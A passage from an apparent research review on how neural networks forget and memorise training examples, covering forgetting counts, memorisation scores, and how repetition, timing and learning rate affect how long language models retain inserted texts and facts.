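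The rankings also carried over between architectures. The ranking from a small convolutional network identified a ResNet-18's unforgettable images reasonably well. A much larger network still performed near its best after training without the 30% of images that the ResNet-18 forgot least.

Unforgettable images tended to be obvious, such as a plane against a clear sky, while the most forgotten ones looked unusual or ambiguous. When Toneva and colleagues gave 20% of the images random labels, those images were among the most forgotten and none was unforgettable. The network forgot the same images much less often when they had their original labels.

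### Do other images keep the unforgettable ones in place?

The most direct evidence comes from an experiment in which a network stopped seeing some images while it trained on others. Toneva and colleagues trained a network in turn on 5,000 unforgettable and 5,000 forgettable CIFAR-10 images, for 20 epochs each. The network lost little accuracy on the unforgettable images while it trained on the forgettable ones, but lost much more on the forgettable images while it trained on the unforgettable ones. Toneva and colleagues suggest that forgettable images can "support" the unforgettable ones.

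Pope's hypothesis predicts this asymmetry if the circuits that recognise a typical plane also help with many unusual planes. But the network may instead have been more confident about the unforgettable images to begin with, so that it took a larger drop in confidence to misclassify them. Suppose that, with two classes, the probability of the right answer drops from 99% to 60% for one image and from 55% to 45% for another. The first drop is much larger, but only the second counts as a forgetting event, because it crosses 50%. Counts of right and wrong answers therefore can't distinguish images whose circuits were repaired by training on other images from images that started far from the class boundary.

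The same study shows that the number of similar images is a poor measure of support, because images can support each other only through features that the network can use. Rearranging the pixels of MNIST lowered the share of unforgettable images from 92% to 75%, even though the number of images of each digit stayed the same and any two images still overlapped in exactly as many pixels. The share presumably fell because a convolutional network relies on local patterns, which the rearrangement destroys.

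The 36 most forgotten images in CIFAR-100 all occur in the training set more than once under different labels, such as a picture labelled both "girl" and "baby". The network was trained on these pictures more often than on most others and still forgot them most, because the updates for one label work against those for the other.

### Easy to lose, or hard to learn?

A forgetting count covers a whole training run, but a measurement from early in the run gives much the same ranking. Paul, Ganguli and Dziugaite (2021), in *Deep Learning on a Data Diet*, introduced the EL2N score, which is the length of the difference between the network's predicted probabilities and the correct answer:

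$$\text{EL2N}(x, y) = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert p(x) - y \rVert_2$$

Here p lists the predicted probabilities, and y has a 1 for the correct class and a 0 for every other class. The average is over several training runs (ten in these experiments). Scores from epoch 20 correlated strongly with forgetting counts from all 200 epochs, and Paul and colleagues used the scores to remove half of CIFAR-10 without losing accuracy.

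This suggests that forgetting counts largely reflect how hard an image is to learn, so they are better evidence about whether general circuits form faster than about whether they last longer. However, in Toneva and colleagues' data, the correlation between when the network first learned an image and how often it forgot it was only 0.56.

Paul and colleagues also reported that the length of an image's gradient could identify important images before any training. *Does 'Deep Learning on a Data Diet' reproduce?* (Kirsch, 2023) confirmed their EL2N result but found that selecting images by their gradients in an untrained network worked no better than selecting them at random. Kirsch traced the original gradient result to a software bug that could load the latest saved network instead of the untrained one. The ranking therefore seems to depend on what the network has begun to learn.

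Most forgetting events don't look like gradual decay either. *Not All Forgetting Is Equal* (Daga and Ramu, 2026) tracked images through fine-tuning, which is further training of an already trained network, using two architectures and two datasets, one of retinal scans and one of bird photographs. Only 0.1% to 0.8% of the images showed a steady decline. The network usually alternated between getting forgotten images right and wrong, as we might expect when every epoch presents them again.

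The ranking was also less reproducible than in Toneva and colleagues' experiments. Correlations between runs, calculated from a fitted rate of forgetting instead of a count, were 0.37 to 0.59. On the retinal scans, correlations were 0.45 and 0.59 between runs of the same architecture and 0.30 between architectures. Which examples a network forgets therefore depends partly on the network.

Daga and Ramu then showed easily forgotten images up to 28 times as often as others while keeping total exposures equal. There was no significant difference from ordinary sampling in any of 48 comparisons, but with three runs per condition, they could not have detected differences smaller than about four percentage points. Because they measured performance on new images, their results also don't show whether the extra exposures helped the network retain the images it saw more often.

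### Forgetting after the exposures stop

*Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting* (Maini, Garg and colleagues, 2022) separates learning from forgetting by dividing each dataset into two halves. A network trains on the first half until it gets every example right, then trains only on the second. A first-half example's learning time is the epoch in the first stage after which the network always gets it right. Its forgetting time is the epoch in the second stage after which the network always gets it wrong.

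An experiment by Maini and colleagues comes close to testing the formation and survival claims separately. They combined the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 into 20 larger ones, each with five subgroups, of 500, 250, 125, 64 and 32 images. They made 20 versions, randomly varying which subgroups were large, so that differences in difficulty would average out. Images from larger subgroups were clearly learned earlier, as the formation claim predicts, but forgetting time had almost no relation to subgroup size.

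That second result is evidence against the survival claim. The second half of the data contained about 250 images from each of the largest subgroups and about 16 from each of the smallest. If updates for similar images preserve what a network has learned, the largest subgroups should have had a big advantage. But the smallest may have had enough support from other images in the same class, which share their label and often some features. The measure also misses any weakening that doesn't change the network's answer.

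In artificial data with almost no support for rare examples, the network did forget them, but much more slowly than it forgot mislabelled examples. Maini and colleagues explain the difference with a linear model in which each group of examples has its own features. A mislabelled example shares its features with many correctly labelled ones, and each update on those pushes its prediction away from the wrong label. A rare example shares almost nothing with the others, so their updates barely affect it, apart from random noise that builds up, and the model forgets it only after much longer training.

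Lacking similar examples is therefore much less harmful than having many that have a different answer. This fits Masip and colleagues' finding that tasks with separate features barely interfere with each other.

Counting forgetting events makes this distinction less clear. Maini and colleagues randomly relabelled 10% of CIFAR-10 and tested how well different scores identified the wrong labels, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. Forgetting time scored 0.94. The number of forgetting events scored only 0.58, and below 0.4 on MNIST and CIFAR-100. The researchers suspect that networks often learn mislabelled images so late that little time remains to forget them. This doesn't necessarily contradict Toneva and colleagues, who ranked images that the network never learned as the most forgotten.

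A weakness of forgetting time is that it depends on the learning rate in the second stage. If that rate is very low, a large network can learn the second half without forgetting the first.

### Memorised images and the long tail

Pope's hypothesis is really about how much other examples support a given one, which forgetting counts measure only indirectly. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, measured something closer to it. Their memorisation value is the probability that a network classifies a training image correctly when that image is in the training set, minus the probability when it is left out:

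$$\text{mem}(i) = P(\text{correct} \mid i \text{ included}) - P(\text{correct} \mid i \text{ left out})$$

Training networks without each image in turn would take millions of runs, so Feldman and Zhang trained thousands of networks on random selections of 70% of the data. For each image, they compared the networks that had trained on it with those that had not. If the first group classifies the image correctly 95% of the time and the second group 20% of the time, the image's memorization value is 0.75. A value near 1 means that the other images provide almost no help in classifying it.

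In CIFAR-100, 18,099 of the 50,000 training images had values above 0.25. Networks can therefore retain many images that other examples support only partly or hardly at all, as long as training keeps presenting them. Memorising circuits can persist even if each one serves few examples.

Feldman and Zhang tested whether this memorisation is useful. If the data have a long tail of unusual cases, a memorised training image may be the only one that helps the network classify a similar new image. They found 1,015 pairs in CIFAR-100 in which a memorised training image substantially improved accuracy on a particular test image. For 774 of the 888 test images involved, only one training image had such an effect. Some pairs were near-duplicates, but most were different pictures that looked very similar.

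Removing the training images in these pairs lowered accuracy on the affected test images from 72% to 45%, and on the whole test set from 76.1% to 73.5%. A circuit that serves only one training example can therefore still work on unseen data, even though it is a memorising circuit by Pope's definition.

If support from other examples protects against forgetting, images with high memorisation values should have more forgetting events. The available evidence is limited and conflicting. *Deep Learning on a Data Diet* compared memorisation values for 1,015 CIFAR-100 images with EL2N scores and forgetting counts, and found no apparent correlation with either. But 1,015 is also the number of pairs that Feldman and Zhang selected, all of which involve a memorised training image. If the comparison used that selection, it left out the well-supported images and would have missed much of any relationship.

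*A Closer Look on Memorization in Tabular Diffusion Model* (2025) studied models that generate rows of data tables. The 5% of training rows that the models memorised most had substantially more forgetting events than the rest. But the models also memorised these rows earlier, which left more time to forget them.

### What can pruning tell us?

Toneva and colleagues concluded that unforgettable images are less informative, because removing them did little harm. They also found that removing 5,000 images usually did more harm if the network had forgotten those images more often. The exception was the most often forgotten images, some of which were probably outliers or mislabeled. When keeping only 40% of CIFAR-10, Paul and colleagues likewise got better results by leaving out about 500 of the highest-scoring images.

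Freese and Theunissen (2026), in *Data Pruning*, revised this reading by removing almost all of the data instead of stopping at a third or a half. When accuracy on CIFAR-10 began to fall, choosing which images to remove by forgetting events or EL2N gave only about two percentage points more accuracy than removing them at random. When very few images were left, networks trained on the easiest ones did better than those trained on the hardest, but a random selection worked best. They conclude that easy images are redundant only while enough similar ones remain.

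When many labels were wrong, removing the least forgotten images first greatly reduced accuracy, because mislabelled images made up a growing share of the remaining training set. Removing the most forgotten images first eliminated many of the wrong labels early and initially improved accuracy.

Pruning experiments also don't test retention, because they train a new network from scratch on each smaller dataset. The results show which examples a network needs to learn the task, but not whether the remaining examples would have preserved an existing circuit.

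### Forgetting counts in language models

In language models, these counts usually lack the advantage of equal exposure, because some facts and phrases occur far more often in text than others. Fine-tuning on a fixed set of examples is an exception. In *SOI Matters*, Vassef, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the language models BERT and XLM-R for ten epochs. They sorted examples into six groups, including those the models always got right, those they never learned, and those they forgot and then relearned. They then tracked how examples changed groups when a model also trained on a second task, language or data source. These changes could reveal how other examples affect forgetting, but they don't show which of those examples caused a given change.

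Other studies compare a model's answers to test questions at different points in training. *Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) followed models through fine-tuning on reasoning. Depending on the model, the final version failed on 6.7% to 30% of competition mathematics questions that an earlier version had answered correctly.

Some such changes are only lucky guesses. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, estimate how many questions guessing would turn from right to wrong:

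$$F_{\text{chance}} = \frac{1 - a_{\text{before}}}{k - 1}\,(1 - a_{\text{after}})$$

Here a is accuracy and k is the number of options per question. If accuracy on four-option questions falls from 80% to 70%, guessing should account for apparent forgetting on about 2% of all questions. After this correction, Harmon and colleagues found mostly low to moderate forgetting when developers trained existing models further. They caution that a model may still have the knowledge but fail to produce it when asked.

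*Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) taught a model one fact after another by repeating statements. For facts about which the model could no longer answer any question correctly, about 69% of the original gain in the statement's log-probability remained. Most of the wrong answers gave the newest fact. A forgetting event can therefore reflect competition between memories as well as the loss of one.

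A forgotten memory can also return without further training on the same example. *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (2025) tracked email addresses that models memorised during training. The models forgot addresses throughout training, but some addresses came back when later training text contained some of the same short token sequences. Updates for other examples had apparently restored part of the memory, which is the kind of repair that Pope's hypothesis requires.

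However, many memories may need little repair. Eichin and colleagues found that other training conflicted with repeated passages, but this conflict was largely absent for memorised passages that occur at most five times in the training data. For most of training, updates for other text were on average nearly at right angles to the gradients of these rare passages. This resembles Maini and colleagues' explanation for why networks are slow to forget rare examples.

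Low interference can't fully explain why the models memorised those rare passages, because passages they didn't memorise had equally low interference. The memorised rare passages also had gradients that lined up better with the updates made when the models trained on them.

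## How does repeating a text change how long a model remembers it?

Researchers can study verbatim memorisation by inserting a text into a model's training data a chosen number of times, then testing whether the model reproduces it word for word. This way, they know exactly how many times the model saw the text and when. Each exposure strengthens the memory, which starts to fade if the model doesn't see the text again. How much the model remembers at the end of training also depends on the learning rate at each exposure and on the training that follows, so it can remember one text and forget another that it saw equally often.

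### From counting duplicates to inserting them

In 2022, Carlini and colleagues reported that the amount of training text a model can reproduce grows with the logarithm of the number of duplicates. By that rule, going from 10 copies to 100 adds as much as going from 100 to 1,000. The same year, Kandpal and colleagues found that removing duplicates from the training data sharply reduced how often models reproduced that data. But often-copied text may also be easier to predict, so natural duplicates can't show how much of the effect comes from repetition itself.

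To control for this in *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining*, von Arx and Dieudonné (2026) trained a three-billion-parameter model on about 103 billion tokens, including book excerpts that appeared between 1 and 128 times. They balanced the repetition groups by how predictable the excerpts were beforehand. They then gave the model 100 tokens from an excerpt and calculated the probability that it would produce exactly the next 32 tokens. A passage counted as extractable if that probability was at least 0.1%, which requires an average probability of about 81% per token. The share of extractable passages again rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of exposures.

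They trained a second model on the same text in a different format. In fill-in-the-middle training, a model sees the beginning and end of a passage and has to predict the middle. The cuts were in different places each time, so each exposure to an excerpt posed a slightly different task. Extraction grew about linearly with the number of repeats. It was lower than in the ordinary model when there were few repeats, but higher at 128. Von Arx and Dieudonné suggest that identical repeats keep reinforcing a single way of predicting the text, while varied repeats spread the reinforcement over several.

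### The same number of copies in a larger dataset

Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) ran a larger set of experiments in *Hubble*. They inserted book passages, biographies and benchmark questions into pretraining data, randomly assigning each text to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. They trained models with one billion and eight billion parameters on either 100 billion or 500 billion tokens.

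The table shows how well a model's loss separates inserted texts from similar ones it was not trained on. The model has one billion parameters and was trained on 500 billion tokens. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation.

| Copies | Average gap between copies | Book passages | Biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| 4 | 60,000 steps | 0.50 | 0.56 |
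| 16 | 15,000 steps | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| 64 | 3,700 steps | 0.73 | 0.93 |
| 256 | 930 steps | 1.00 | 1.00 |

By this measure, a few copies have almost no effect. The measure is fairly insensitive, though, because the differences in how hard texts are to predict are much larger than the effect of one exposure. Tests of exact reproduction can be even less sensitive. For news-style passages from Wikipedia, the larger model trained on 100 billion tokens had measurably lower loss after 4 copies but reproduced more text only after 16 or more.

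Models memorised a text less when the same number of copies was spread through a larger dataset. Wei and colleagues conclude that memorisation depends on how often a text appears relative to the size of the dataset. A text with 256 copies came up about every 190 steps in the smaller dataset and every 930 steps in the larger one, so training on other text could damage the memory for about five times as long between repeats. The retention law of Gao and colleagues predicts this, because it uses the text's frequency per step rather than its total number of copies.

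### When the copies stop

Wei and colleagues also trained six models in which the insertions came only during one half or one quarter of training. The model that saw the texts only in the first quarter had not memorised them by the end of training. For texts with 256 copies, memorisation rose as the model saw more copies, peaked once it had seen them all, and then declined. Models memorised most when all the copies came in the last quarter, more than when they were spread over the whole run.

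This fits Pope's view that stored text lasts only while training keeps repairing it. A higher learning rate can't explain the advantage of late copies, because the rate averaged about a sixth as much in the last quarter of training as in the first.

Weight decay probably can't explain the forgetting by itself either. With the settings in *Hubble*, the formula that Bordt and colleagues used implies that decay alone would leave about 35% to 53% of the direct contribution that an update in the first quarter of training made to the weights. Updates for other text therefore probably caused some of the forgetting, as they did in the experiments by Bordt and colleagues.

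In Eichin and colleagues' study of the Pythia models, updates for other text helped until about step 128 with memorised passages that occur more than five times in the training data. From step 256 these updates worked against the passages, and the conflict grew until the end of training.

The passages' own updates could make up for this. AdamW rescales every update, so a passage's update points only partly in the direction that would help it most. The cosine between the two directions was 0.3 to 0.4 for the repeated passages that the model memorised, compared with about 0.18 for passages it did not memorise. So the memorised passages had more repeats, and each repeat was also unusually effective. These figures come from simulated updates and only 32 passages per group.

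Memorised text also depends on circuits that training on other text maintains. *Position* (2026) describes experiments that transferred internal activity between models to find what produces memorised tokens. In over half of the successful cases, the transferred activity came only from components that serve general language modelling. According to the paper, a model that seems to have memorised a text from one exposure has often reconstructed it from a template or a common pattern.

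### A flat result that hides forgetting

Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of a single exposure in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* by repeating the final stage of pretraining for OLMo 2 1B, an open language model. During this stage, the learning rate falls linearly to zero over 50 billion tokens. They matched 7,814 pairs of documents by source, length and difficulty, and inserted one document from each pair, chosen at random, into the training data. The developers' own run used the same data in the same order without the insertions, so it shows what the model would have been like without them.

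A document's gain is the increase in its average log-probability per token compared with the developers' run. Banaei and colleagues inserted one document of each pair and subtracted the gain of the other, to remove what the model had learned from similar text. For documents inserted once, the difference averaged 0.0221 at the end of training, which would raise a token's probability from 10% to about 10.2%. The effect is tiny, but the inserted document had the larger gain in 85% of pairs.

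Banaei and colleagues measured the gain at 24 checkpoints and found that it jumped after each document's exposure and then fell. The final gains alone didn't show this forgetting, because documents inserted early ended with almost the same gain as documents inserted late, even over 45 billion tokens.

| Time of exposure | Peak gain | Share of peak left at the end | Final gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before update 4,000 | 0.0843 | 21% | about 0.018 |
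| After update 20,000 | 0.0217 | 82% | about 0.018 |

Early exposures came at a high learning rate and had a large effect, but later training erased most of it. Late exposures had a smaller effect, but there was less training left to erase it. As a result, early and late exposures had almost the same lasting effect.

Across all these documents, the model kept 68% of its peak gain after 1,000 to 2,000 further updates, 39% after 4,000 to 6,000, and 19% after 12,000 to 16,000. The true figures are lower because the model had already lost some of the gain by the first measurement, which came an average of 495 updates after the exposure.

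The flat result depends on the learning-rate schedule. In *Hubble*, where late copies had a clear advantage, the learning rate fell to a tenth of its peak instead of to zero. Those models were also trained from scratch, while OLMo had already trained on four trillion tokens. A network's internal features may change more early in training.

The models forgot much less after pretraining. Banaei and colleagues put both models through OLMo's full post-training, which turns a pretrained model into an assistant, and 89% of the average gain remained. The gain first fell to 70% of its earlier value during supervised fine-tuning, then returned to 90% during the next stage, which trains the model to prefer some answers over others. The model didn't see the documents again in that stage, so it had retained some of what it seemed to have forgotten.

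### How repeats add up

Banaei and colleagues inserted other scientific papers up to 32 times. The gain was 0.0232 for one copy, 0.1593 for eight and 0.7258 for 32, which is roughly proportional to the number of copies. Even the gain from 32 copies would raise a token's probability from 10% to only about 21%, far below the 81% average in von Arx and Dieudonné's test. A model's memory of a text can therefore grow steadily over many copies before the model can reproduce the text.

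These results suggest a simple approximation, in which each exposure makes its own contribution and the contributions fade separately:

$$M(T) \approx \sum_k \eta(t_k)\, s(t_k, T)$$

M is the strength of the memory at the end of training, T, η is the learning rate at the k-th exposure, and s is the fraction of that exposure's contribution that remains. The approximation is rough. In the OLMo experiment, the learning rate fell about tenfold between the early and late groups, but the measured peak fell only about fourfold. This may be partly because the early group had lost more by the first measurement.

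If the approximation holds, repeating a text gives the model a stronger memory to start with but doesn't slow forgetting. The stronger memory takes longer to fade below the level needed to use it. The OLMo figures suggest the gain halves in roughly 3,500 updates. At that rate, doubling the number of copies would keep the memory above a given level for only about 3,500 more updates, and the memory from 128 copies would last about 24,500 updates longer than the memory from one. This extrapolates from documents inserted once, and assumes the repeats come close together and the rate of forgetting stays constant.

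The sum also explains why dataset size mattered in *Hubble*. In a run much longer than a memory lasts, the effects of early copies have faded by the end, so the result depends on how densely the copies occur. In a short run, most copies still contribute, so the total count predicts the result better. For Pope's hypothesis, this means regular reinforcement can maintain a circuit without making it last longer once the reinforcement stops.

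Training on similar documents also helped. Compared with the developers' run, the model improved by 0.0421 on papers that Banaei and colleagues never inserted, because it had trained on so many papers that they did insert. That is nearly twice the 0.0232 it gained on a paper from seeing that paper itself. Most of the improvement on a typical inserted paper therefore came from what it shared with other papers, which is the kind of reinforcement that Pope's argument depends on.

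### Moving the same copies around

In *Unmasking the Secret Code*, Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) varied when each text appeared in training while keeping the number of appearances fixed. The texts were canaries, which are made-up training examples containing a secret, such as a customer's name with a four-digit code. They fine-tuned models, so the runs were much shorter than in pretraining.

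The recall test hid the code in the input and ranked all 10,000 possible codes by the probability the model gave each one. The score is log₂(10,000/rank), where rank is the position of the correct code. It is 13.29 if the correct code ranks first and 1 if it ranks 5,000th, which is about where guessing would put it.

In one experiment, GPT-OSS-20B was fine-tuned to classify banking questions and shown each canary eight times, all in the same fifth of training. The table gives median scores at the end of training.

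| Learning rate | First fifth | Middle fifth | Last fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 3.68 | 8.74 | 13.29 |
| Falling | 8.76 | 8.16 | 1.32 |

Models trained with a constant learning rate remembered the canaries they saw last best, but models trained with a falling learning rate remembered those canaries worst, because the updates at the end of training were too small to teach them much. The two schedules also had different peak learning rates, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the decline.

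A better-controlled experiment used four models that process both images and text, with the same peak learning rate for the constant and falling schedules. Each canary appeared twice, the second time about 50%, 73% or 95% of the way through training. In every model and every run, canaries that last appeared later again scored higher with the constant learning rate and lower with the falling one.

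Schwarzschild and colleagues also tested each group of canaries 16 to 23 updates after its last appearance, so that the model had about as long to forget each one. With a falling learning rate, canaries shown later in training still scored lower, so the learning rate at exposure has an effect that recency can't explain. With a constant rate, later canaries still scored higher. Perhaps seeing earlier canaries had made the model better at learning new ones.

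Another experiment makes that plausible. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on 64 canaries, each shown eight times at fixed points in training, and added a second group of 64. Moving the second group from just after the first to just before it raised scores for 86% of the canaries in the first group, with a median increase of 4.77. Those canaries still appeared the same number of times and at the same points in training. The second group may have helped when it came earlier or interfered when it came later, and the experiment can't separate these two effects.

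### Does spacing matter?

In the image-and-text experiment, Schwarzschild and colleagues also varied the number of updates between each canary's two appearances. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, with a falling learning rate, canaries that appeared 125 updates apart scored higher than those that appeared 16 updates apart, regardless of when the last appearance came.

This resembles the spacing effect in human memory, in which people remember material better when they spread out their study sessions. But a wider gap also puts the first appearance earlier in training, when the learning rate is higher. For the latest group, the schedule implies that the learning rate at the first appearance was more than ten times as high with the wide gap as with the narrow one. Schwarzschild and colleagues note that this may help explain the result. A fair test of spacing would need the same learning rate at both appearances.

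Spacing repeats could still help if the timing depends on what the model is about to lose. *When to Review* (2026) schedules repeats during continued pretraining with an algorithm designed for human learners, taking poor prediction of a text as a sign that it needs review. Models trained this way recovered old knowledge that ordinary continued training had lost, and at the larger of two model sizes they kept more of their general ability than models trained with uniform review of old text. The tests used questions about Wikipedia and code, so they don't show whether this schedule would preserve exact wording.

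None of these variables predicts retention in every setting. The number of copies predicts it well when the copies are spread evenly over runs of the same length with the same schedule. When timing varies, the learning rate at exposure and the amount of later training matter more, and they often have opposite effects. The evidence for an independent effect of spacing is the weakest.

### Hundreds of repeats and almost no memory

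Even many repetitions do little if the model can already predict the text another way. Schwarzschild and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen3-14B to answer financial questions and add a reference code to each answer. When the input hid the code, so that the model had to memorise it, the median score reached its maximum within 32 exposures. When the input included the code, the score was still only 0.87 after 512 exposures.

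In the second case, the model learned to copy the code from its input. When the researchers put a different code in the input, the model copied that one just as readily. Once copying works well, almost no gradient is left to reinforce a memory of the code. A general circuit can therefore prevent a memorising circuit from forming, however often the example appears.

Both this result and the seemingly contradictory experiments of Singh and colleagues depend on how much error the copying circuit leaves for memorisation to correct. In those experiments, memorised labels slowly displaced a copying circuit that was probably slightly inaccurate. The circuit no longer faded once the match in the context was exact.

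### When repeated text damages copying

Repeating some texts very often can also weaken a copying circuit that helps the model with many other texts. In *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022) trained language models of many sizes on 100 billion tokens each. Most of the text was unique, and the rest came from a small set of documents repeated many times. They varied both the share of repeated text and the number of repeats.

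When repeated text made up 10% of the training tokens, a moderate number of repeats did the most damage, and far fewer or far more did much less. A model with 800 million parameters did worst at about 100 repeats, performing almost as badly on new text as a normal model with 340 million.

All these runs used 10 billion tokens of repeated text, so the total reinforcement that text received can't explain the difference. The runs differed in how much distinct text the model had to memorise, which was a billion tokens with 10 repeats, 100 million with 100 repeats, and one million with 10,000 repeats. Hernandez and colleagues suspect that in the middle range, the model can just about memorise the text, but doing so uses up much of its capacity. In line with this, the damage peaked where the loss on the repeated text approached zero.

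Researchers tested copying by giving models the first paragraph of a Harry Potter book 11 times in a row. A model that copies well uses the earlier copies to predict each new one better. When only 3% of the training data was repeated, but the most damaging number of times, models copied as poorly as normal models a third of their size, although they predicted new text in general no worse than models about 15% smaller. In the worst cases, seeing more copies of the paragraph didn't improve the model's predictions at all.

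Repeated data also damaged induction heads, the attention heads that do much of this copying. They work as part of a two-head circuit that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts that the token that followed it will come next again. With 3% repeated data, the heads' ability to find the earlier occurrence fell, on average, to that of a model about 1.5 times smaller.

By Pope's count, the model should have kept its copying circuit, because the circuit helps with any text in which something recurs, while the memory of a repeated document helps only with that document. Once the model has memorised the repeated documents, they reinforce copying much less, but they make up only 3% of the data, so this removes at most about 3% of the circuit's reinforcement. Such a small reduction is unlikely to explain such a large loss. Competition for the same weights is a more plausible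 cause, since the repeated documents produce many consistent updates that store their wording and don't improve copying.

However, the tests of copying and induction heads compare models trained on different data, so they don't show whether the repeated text broke a circuit that had already formed or kept it from developing fully. The evidence that models lost ability in general is clearer. In some runs where 90% of the tokens were repeated, the loss on new text fell, rose midway through training and then fell again.

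The share of repeated text also matters. *Hubble* found no loss of general ability when the inserted copies made up at most 0.08% of the tokens.

Memorizing repeated text can harm a model's performance even after the model forgets the text. When Hernandez and colleagues fine-tuned a model that had trained on repeated text, it forgot that text but still performed worse than a model that had first trained on unique text, or even one trained from scratch.

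## How many exposures does a language model need to learn and keep a rare fact?

A model may be able to repeat text that states a fact word for word without being able to answer a question about it, or the reverse. Researchers therefore test recall by asking for the fact outside its original passage. In their experiments, models have needed from about ten to about a thousand exposures. The number depends on how much other training comes between exposures, how much the model has to store, and what it has already learned.

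### Counting the documents behind an answer

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023) took a large set of trivia questions and counted the training documents that mention both the subject and the answer of each one. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted documents that mention both Dante and Florence. The largest BLOOM model's accuracy rose from 25% on questions with 10 such documents to over 55% on questions with 10,000.

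Questions about rare facts don't seem to be harder in themselves. People who could read the relevant text did best on questions about the facts that appeared in the fewest documents, and so did models when the input included the paragraph with the answer.

To test whether the documents cause the recall, Kandpal and colleagues trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice. The second time, they removed every relevant document for a sample of questions, 100 from each frequency band, which cut the training data by about 30%. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents. It changed little on questions with few, but the original model had mostly failed those too, so the test provides little evidence about rare facts. It also can't show how accuracy depends on the number of exposures, because the researchers removed all of each question's documents rather than only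 some of them.

The counts are also rough. When the researchers read a sample of 300 relevant documents, only 33% contained enough information to answer the question. A fact with 100 relevant documents may therefore have had only about 33 real exposures.

In *From Data to Knowledge*, Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025) counted sentences instead of documents and trained eight models with 172 to 432 million parameters on the same Wikipedia text. On multiple-choice questions, the models scored 26% to 33% on facts with fewer than 1,024 matching sentences and 79% to 89% on the rest. The curve the researchers fitted to the results starts at 12% for facts with no matching sentence. They suggest that this is because the count misses some mentions or because models make educated guesses from related facts.

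### What one exposure does

In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) used invented facts so that they could control every exposure. They had GPT-4 write 120 passages about things that don't exist, such as the fortieth government of Mars, and mixed them into the training data as they continued pretraining partly trained OLMo models. Some passages appeared once, and others appeared ten times, 100 steps apart, either word for word or in a new paraphrase each time. After every step, the researchers measured the log-probability of short answers at the ends of test sentences. Some test sentences came straight from the passages, some reworded them, and the hardest required the model to combine several statements.

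The log-probability jumped after each exposure, then fell until the next one. The first jump was the largest, and later ones were roughly equal in size. Exact repeats raised the log-probability more than paraphrases did, even on reworded test sentences. But the model forgot exactly repeated facts faster than paraphrased ones, and about 1,000 steps after the last exposure their log-probabilities were nearly equal.

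A model trained on 1.5 trillion tokens gained no more from each exposure to a fact than one trained on 170 billion, so longer pretraining doesn't seem to make models learn facts faster. Chang and colleagues suggest that more data helps because more facts then appear often enough for the model to retain them.

They also measured R, the share of the total gain that remained t steps after the peak. It fell along a roughly straight line when plotted against the logarithm of t:

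$$R(t) \approx a \log_{10}\frac{\tau}{t}$$

Here a is the share lost with each tenfold increase in t, and τ is the time at which the line reaches zero. For the seven-billion-parameter model after 500 billion tokens, a was 0.23 and τ was about 87 billion tokens (21,000 steps) when the passages were paraphrased and the test sentences reworded. On this line, the remaining share is 53% after 100 steps and 30% after 1,000.

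### Is there a threshold?

Chang and colleagues conclude that there is a learnability threshold. If exposures to a fact are further apart than this threshold, the model loses what it gained from each one before the next and never learns the fact, however long training continues.

The table applies their line to a training run of 1.5 trillion tokens, assuming that exposures come at regular intervals and that the gain from each one fades independently. The last column shows the total gain remaining from all earlier exposures just before a new one, as a multiple of the gain from a single exposure.

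| Exposures in the run | Tokens between exposures | Share of one gain left at the next exposure | Total left from earlier exposures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 88 billion | 0% | 0 |
| 100 | 15 billion | 18% | 0.4 |
| 1,000 | 1.5 billion | 41% | 5.5 |
| 10,000 | 150 million | 64% | 58 |

On these assumptions, the total stops growing after 87 billion tokens. A fact with one exposure every 15 billion tokens would never build up more than about 1.4 gains.

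The evidence for a sharp threshold is weak, however. Training continued for only about 1,500 steps after the last exposures, so τ is extrapolated to about 14 times that length. Whether a threshold exists also depends on the shape of the forgetting curve. Chang and colleagues call it a power law, which would approach zero without reaching it, but they fitted a logarithmic curve, which does reach zero. A power law that matches their curve at 100 and 1,000 steps would be almost identical to it at 1,500, with 27% of the gain left instead of 26%, but at 21,000 steps it would have 14% left instead of nothing. Gains that fade this slowly would add up without limit over repeated exposures, even for a very rare fact.

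The gains that Banaei and colleagues tracked hadn't vanished after 12,000 to 16,000 updates, but the model's learning rate was falling to zero, which slows forgetting. Chang and colleagues also caution that the real threshold may differ from τ and probably varies between facts, depending on how many related facts the data contain. Facts seem more likely to become gradually harder to learn as they get rarer than to become unlearnable at a particular interval between exposures.

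Minibatch size also matters. When Chang and colleagues made the minibatch 16 times smaller, τ fell from 87 billion tokens to 2.5 billion. Most of this drop occurred because each step covered fewer tokens. Measured in steps, τ fell only from about 21,000 to 9,400. But with the smaller minibatch, a fact that appears once every billion tokens has 16 times as many updates between exposures, and each update can weaken what the model learned. This supports Pope's emphasis on the gaps between reinforcing updates, although the smaller minibatch also made the jump at each exposure larger.

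### From ten exposures to a thousand

In *What the Loss Curve Misses*, Lu and Zhang (2026) measured how recall rises with the number of exposures. They trained small models (about 43 million parameters) on a billion tokens of web text mixed with biographies of 20,000 invented people. Each person appeared between 1 and 256 times. The models rarely learned facts that appeared eight times or fewer. Recall rose from 20% to 80% between about 10 and 100 exposures.

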